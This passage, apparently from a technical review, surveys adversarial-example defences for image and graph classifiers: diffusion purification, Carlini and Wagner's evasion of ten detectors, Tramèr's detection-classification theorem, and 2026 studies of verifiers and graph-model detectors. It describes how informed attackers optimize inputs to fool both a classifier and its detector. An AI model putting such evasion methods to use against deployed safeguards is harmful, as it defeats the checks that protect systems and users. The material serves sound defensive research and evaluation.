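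Text is harder to preserve than product photos. Many diffusion models work on pictures of 256×256 pixels, and shrinking an input to that size can make small text unreadable. On questions about photographs containing text, shrinking the input before purification reduced accuracy by 35.7 percentage points. Dividing the full-size photograph into overlapping tiles, purifying each and taking a vote over 20 runs reduced accuracy by only 4.0 points.

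One purifier in the study, SSNI, estimates how abnormal an input looks and adds more noise to the more abnormal ones. This worked worse than adding the same amount of noise to every page. When the two methods were equally accurate on unaltered pages, SSNI was 56.7% accurate under attack, compared with 75.0% for the fixed noise level. Broad, smooth perturbations raised SSNI's estimate for the altered photo by only about 1%, so it added almost no extra noise.

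The main purifier kept 87.5% accuracy against a wider set of attacks by people unaware of it, but only 57.5% when attackers could take it into account. With JPEG compression, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3%. A version of the purifier that added more noise to most of the page kept 80.8% against informed attackers, but it reduced accuracy on unaltered pages by 5.3 points, compared with 3.0 for the main version. Lin and colleagues describe the results against informed attackers as upper bounds because a stronger attack could reduce them further, as happened with DiffPure.

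## What happens when the attacker knows the detector

Most of the detection rates so far come from tests in which the attacker ignored the detector. But a similarity score is a function of the input, like the classifier's loss, so an attacker who knows the detector can look for an input that gets the wrong label and also scores as normal. Biggio and colleagues did something like this as early as 2013, when they added the term that pulled altered PDF files towards regions dense with legitimate ones.

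An input that fools both the classifier and the detector may not exist within the attacker's budget, or the attacker may fail to find it. Researchers therefore measure how often the search succeeds and how much more the attacker has to change the original to fool the detector too. A failed search is hard to interpret because the attack may simply have been badly designed.

### Ten detectors against an informed attacker

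Carlini and Wagner attacked the ten detectors with full knowledge of each and evaded them all. By their count, five made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two made a real difference only on simple data. The table gives the average L2 change that fooled the classifier with and without some of these defences.

| Defence | Data | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
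| Averaging each 3×3 block of pixels | Handwritten digits | 2.05 | No increase |
| Extra label for adversarial inputs | Handwritten digits | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Second network that reads the image | Handwritten digits | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Second network that reads the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Random switching | Handwritten digits | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Kernel density | Handwritten digits | 2.05 | 3.81 |

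A change of 2.05 spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels alters each pixel by about 19 brightness levels out of 255, and a change of 3.81 alters each by about 35. People begin to notice the tampering at the larger size. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial pictures looked the same as the originals for every defence.

Detectors that were neural networks did worst. This is unsurprising, since a network trained to recognise attacks is another classifier with the same weakness as the one it protects.

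One detector was an almost direct test of the off-manifold idea. It ranked the directions in pixel space by how much normal images vary along them, then flagged images that differed from normal ones in the lowest-ranked directions. Carlini and Wagner changed images only along the highest-ranked directions, and the detector missed the altered images.

A related defence kept only the 25 highest-ranked directions of each digit. Fooling a simple network then took a change nearly three times as large as when it used all 784 directions. But almost any undefended convolutional network was harder to attack than this one, and discarding directions did not make a convolutional network more robust. Removing the directions in which normal images vary little therefore still leaves many adversarial examples in the remaining directions.

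Keeping the detector's parameters secret didn't help much either. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks with the defence that adds an extra label, each on a different half of the training data, and made adversarial examples for one of them. These fooled the other 98% of the time, with an average change of 5.3, compared with 5.1 when neither network had the defence. Against kernel density, an attacker who had only 5% of the training data, none of it used by the defender, did as well as one with full knowledge.

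### Conflicting results for kernel density

On CIFAR-10, the kernel density detector failed even against an attack that wasn't designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner found that 80% of their adversarial images had a higher density than the originals, so the detector would have rated them as more normal.

Feinman and colleagues had found almost the opposite, with a lower density for 92.4% of Carlini-Wagner examples. Ma and colleagues' AUC of 91.4% also suggests that density can separate these examples from normal CIFAR-10 pictures. Different networks or bandwidths may explain the disagreement. Carlini and Wagner's printed formula also lacks the minus sign in the exponent, but their detector worked on digits, so the experiment probably used the correct formula.

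The 80% figure therefore may not apply to every version of the detector. But it shows that an attack can raise the density by accident, so an attacker who tries to raise it will probably succeed.

On digits, kernel density forced the attacker to make larger changes than any other detector did. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the detector's similarity to a nearest-neighbour classifier on the network's embeddings, and similar methods were already known to resist attacks on digits.

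### A badly designed attack can flatter a detector

The random-switching detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples in the first informed attack, which might have been mistaken for evidence of robustness. Carlini and Wagner worked out that the detector's score changed too unevenly for their search to follow. They redesigned the attack to fool many randomly altered copies of the network at once, and it then succeeded 98% of the time.

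Carlini and Wagner considered the defence that runs many random versions of a network the only one of the ten that wasn't completely broken. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 change needed to fool it rose at least fivefold, to 1.1. An input that fools many random versions of a network has to be about as general as one that transfers to a separate network, which requires a larger change. But 1.1 is only about five brightness levels per value when spread evenly, and people couldn't see it.

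Defenders later began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, but this didn't solve the problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry examined thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks, and got past all of them, usually by fitting the attack more closely to the defence. The later re-evaluations of DiffPure followed the same pattern.

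A designer's own adaptive test gives an upper limit on robustness, and the designer has little incentive to keep improving an attack that has just failed.

### Five detectors in 2026

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, attacked five detectors that protected a ResNet-18 classifier. They made a separate attack for each detector, aiming for a chosen wrong label within an L∞ budget of 8/255. They set the detectors' thresholds to flag about 5% of normal images.

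The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples that each detector accepted. This share is close to the bypass rate defined earlier, because at least 96.4% of attempts fooled the classifier. The datasets are CIFAR-10; a set of house-number photographs; and STL-10, which contains larger colour photographs.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest label probability | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
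| Energy, which combines all the logits | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Logistic regression on internal activity | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Verifier trained on adaptive attacks | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |

The Mahalanobis detector was simplified and ignored correlations between the values in an embedding. The full method of Lee and colleagues accounts for them and might do better, but that alone seems unlikely to stop an attacker who knows the correlations.

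On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector's AUC was 0.55%, far below the 50% of random guessing. The detector scored nearly every adversarial image as more normal than nearly every real one. A defender could also flag inputs that score as too normal, but an attacker who knew this could stop at an ordinary score. In their attack on kernel density detection, Carlini and Wagner had already aimed for no more than the density of a typical training image.

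The verifier is a second network that starts as a copy of the classifier. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained it to give the original labels to adversarial examples designed to fool both networks. The system rejects an image if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's label.

Adaptive training accounts for almost all of the verifier's advantage. On CIFAR-10, attackers bypassed the verifier 53.8% of the time with this training and 99.8% of the time without it.

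During training, the researchers also pushed the adversarial examples to resemble the target class's typical internal activity, which they call its signature. This didn't improve detection. When they left it out, the bypass rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 57.2% to 51.1%. The signatures did make the verifier more accurate on normal images.

Two other L∞ attacks, not used in training, had almost the same bypass rates as the original attack. An L2 attack was much more successful, with bypass rates of 95.6% on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on house numbers, but only 37.6% on STL-10.

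The size of the L2 budget probably explains much of this. It was 3.0 on all three datasets, but an L∞ change of 8/255 to a CIFAR-10 picture has an L2 length of at most 1.74, so the L2 attacker could make a much larger change overall, as well as a different kind. STL-10 pictures are normally 96×96 pixels, so the same budget, spread evenly, changes each value by less than five brightness levels, compared with about 14 on CIFAR-10. The STL-10 result is therefore weak evidence that the verifier copes with L2 attacks.

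### Why robust detection implies robust classification

The verifier's training closely resembles adversarial training and similarly reduces accuracy on normal images. On CIFAR-10, the verifier was 85.7% accurate on these images, compared with 93.4% for the original classifier. The resemblance may not be a coincidence, because Florian Tramèr proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) as Hard as Classifying Them* (2022) that a detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust at ε/2, although the classifier may be impossibly slow.

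Let f be a combined classifier and detector, which either labels an input or rejects it. f is robust at ε for an image x with correct label y if it labels x as y and either labels as y or rejects every other input within ε of x.

The new classifier g never rejects. Given an input z, it searches all the inputs within ε/2 of z, including z itself, until it finds one that f accepts, and returns f's label for that input. Suppose that an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get z. Then g returns y, for these reasons:

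1. The search finds something, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and f accepts x.
2. Whatever input w it finds is within ε/2 of z, and z is within ε/2 of x, so w is within ε of x.
3. Within that distance, f gives only the label y or a rejection. Since f accepted w, its label must be y.

The search makes g impractical. When ε/2 is 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to nine brightness levels, so the number of pictures to search can have more than 2,900 digits.

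The theorem is still useful for checking claims. Suppose a detector's designers report that, for 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures, the system accepts the original with the correct label and no L∞ attack up to 16/255 makes it accept a wrong label. If that were true, then by the theorem g would be at least 90% accurate under any attack up to 8/255. The best network in the RobustBench table was 71.07% accurate under AutoAttack. Years of adversarial training have not solved this problem, so it is more likely that the designers tested the detector with a weak attack.

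The verifier's CIFAR-10 result passes this check easily. The classifier was about 93% accurate, and the verifier stopped about 43% of the successful attacks on it. After allowing for false alarms, this would imply a slow classifier with roughly 35% to 40% accuracy at 4/255. Existing classifiers do much better, so the claim is believable but not very impressive.

### What the proof leaves open

The theorem shows only that a fast, robust detector would imply that a robust classifier exists, which could be too slow to run. It doesn't rule out such a detector, and finding one might therefore be much easier than finding a fast, robust classifier.

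The argument also works in reverse, which gives detection a factor-of-two advantage in distance. Given a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2, a slow detector can reject an input z if the classifier gives any input within ε/2 of z a different label from z. The detector accepts the original input x, since everything within ε/2 of x has the correct label. If an attacker finds a z within ε of x that has a wrong label, the midpoint between z and x is within ε/2 of both. The midpoint therefore has the correct label, which differs from z's, so the detector rejects z.

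The midpoint argument works for L2 and L∞ if we ignore the rounding of pixel values. A classifier with 71% robust accuracy at 8/255 would therefore give a detector that protects 71% of images at 16/255, where the classifier alone would probably do much worse. In this sense, rejecting an input is easier than labelling it correctly, but only by a factor of two in perturbation size.

The proof also applies only to defences that judge each input separately, so it doesn't cover query comparison. The theorem doesn't limit how well a detector can do against attackers who don't know about it.

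### When hiding makes the attack harder

Even if an attacker can evade a detector, doing so may require a larger change to the input or make the attack succeed less often. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off for a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. The detector uses two scores. The first comes from small networks, trained on normal images, that reconstruct the activity of earlier layers from that of the last layer. Large errors concentrated in a few layers suggest an attack. The second score measures how much a slight transformation of the image changes the classifier's output, relative to how much it changes the classifier's internal activity.

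For 1,000 successful PGD examples on CIFAR-10, Yun and colleagues compared the direction that would make the classifier's error worse with the direction that would lower the reconstruction score. The two directions pointed at least partly against each other for 99.8% of the examples, with a median cosine of −0.76. (A cosine of −1 would mean exactly opposite directions.)

This conflict applies only in the immediate surroundings of each example, and an attacker can take a longer route to an input that satisfies both aims. When the attack targeted the classifier and the combined score together, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the system protected only 21% to 23% of the images that the classifier originally got right, at a false-positive rate of 5%. An image counts as protected if the attack failed to cause an error or the detector caught it.

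Against a different adaptive attack, designed specifically to evade detectors, the layer detector protected 33.7% of images at the same budget. BEYOND, a detector that compares an image with altered copies of itself in another network's embedding, protected 13.8%, and four older detectors protected none. With a budget of 0.01, about a third as large, BEYOND did better than the layer detector, protecting 88.4% of images compared with 75.4%.

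The layer detector had an AUC of 99.99% against AutoAttack and protected 97.6% of images against a query attack. AutoAttack takes no account of detectors, and the query attack used only the classifier's outputs and did not try to evade the detector. These results therefore give little evidence of how well the detector would work against an attacker who knows about it.

Combining the detector with an adversarially trained classifier worked far better, protecting about 93% of images under the joint attack at the same budget and false-positive rate. Part of this protection must come from the classifier. Mądry and colleagues' network, for example, kept about 57% of its originally correct answers under seven-step PGD without any detector. The combination looks promising because the attacker has to fool a more robust classifier while also evading the detector, but a better-designed attack could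 still lower the 93% figure.

### Hiding in models of graphs

The clearest evidence that evading a detector can weaken an attack comes from a different kind of data: networks of linked items, such as scientific papers connected by citations. In *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation*, Kumar and Mishra (2026) studied models that classify these items. Their detector measures how typical a model's internal representation of an item is, using Mahalanobis distance for the two models in the table below. It is two-sided, so it flags representations that are suspiciously typical as well as unusual ones.

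The attacker was given a growing incentive to keep the representation normal. Attack success is the share of the model's accuracy that the attack destroys. The incentive is scaled differently for the two models, so rows can be compared only within a model.

| Emphasis on hiding | GraphAny: attack success | GraphAny: AUC | GFT: attack success | GFT: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 100% | 48% | 100% |
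| Low | 12% | 54% | 58% | 87% |
| Medium | 6% | 60% | 38% | 88% |
| High | 3% | 72% | 23% | 88% |
| Highest | 1% | 75% | 18% | 88% |

On GraphAny, the attacker could make detection little better than guessing, but only by giving up about two thirds of the attack's effect. When the attacker put more emphasis on hiding, attack success fell to 1% and the attack became easier to detect again, because the representations were too typical.

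GFT's results are less reassuring than they first appear. When the attacker made a small effort to hide from the detector, attack success rose from 48% to 58% and the AUC fell, so over that range the attacker faced no trade-off between hiding and success. Kumar and Mishra don't give the detection rates for these informed attacks. They emphasise that the AUC never fell below about 87%, but a detector with that AUC can still have a low detection rate at the thresholds a service could tolerate.

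The attack on GFT also changed the model's internal numbers directly. Kumar and Mishra had no way to produce the same change with a real input, so an attacker limited to real inputs might be less successful.

A more targeted attack made representations resemble those of a chosen wrong class. On GraphAny, it fooled a detector that compares items with their predicted class, but it succeeded only 1.5% of the time. On GFT, it succeeded 66% of the time and largely evaded the class-based detector, whose AUC fell to 60%. A detector that compares items with all normal data still had an AUC of 85%. This is a reason to keep the general detector even if the class-based one works better against ordinary attacks.

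Kumar and Mishra suggest that detection works best when normal representations vary in few directions. GraphAny's representations had about five dimensions and GFT's about three, measured by the participation ratio that Salvatore and colleagues used for images. ZeroG's had 73, and its detector caught only 8% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%, even though the attacker didn't try to hide. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because the more ways normal data can vary, the more ways an attacker can change an input without making it look abnormal.

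Trying to undo the attack on GraphAny worked less well than detecting it. Rescaling the representation to a standard range reduced the attack's success rate from 38% to 11% when the attacker didn't know about the defence. An attacker who knew about the rescaling raised the success rate to 39%.
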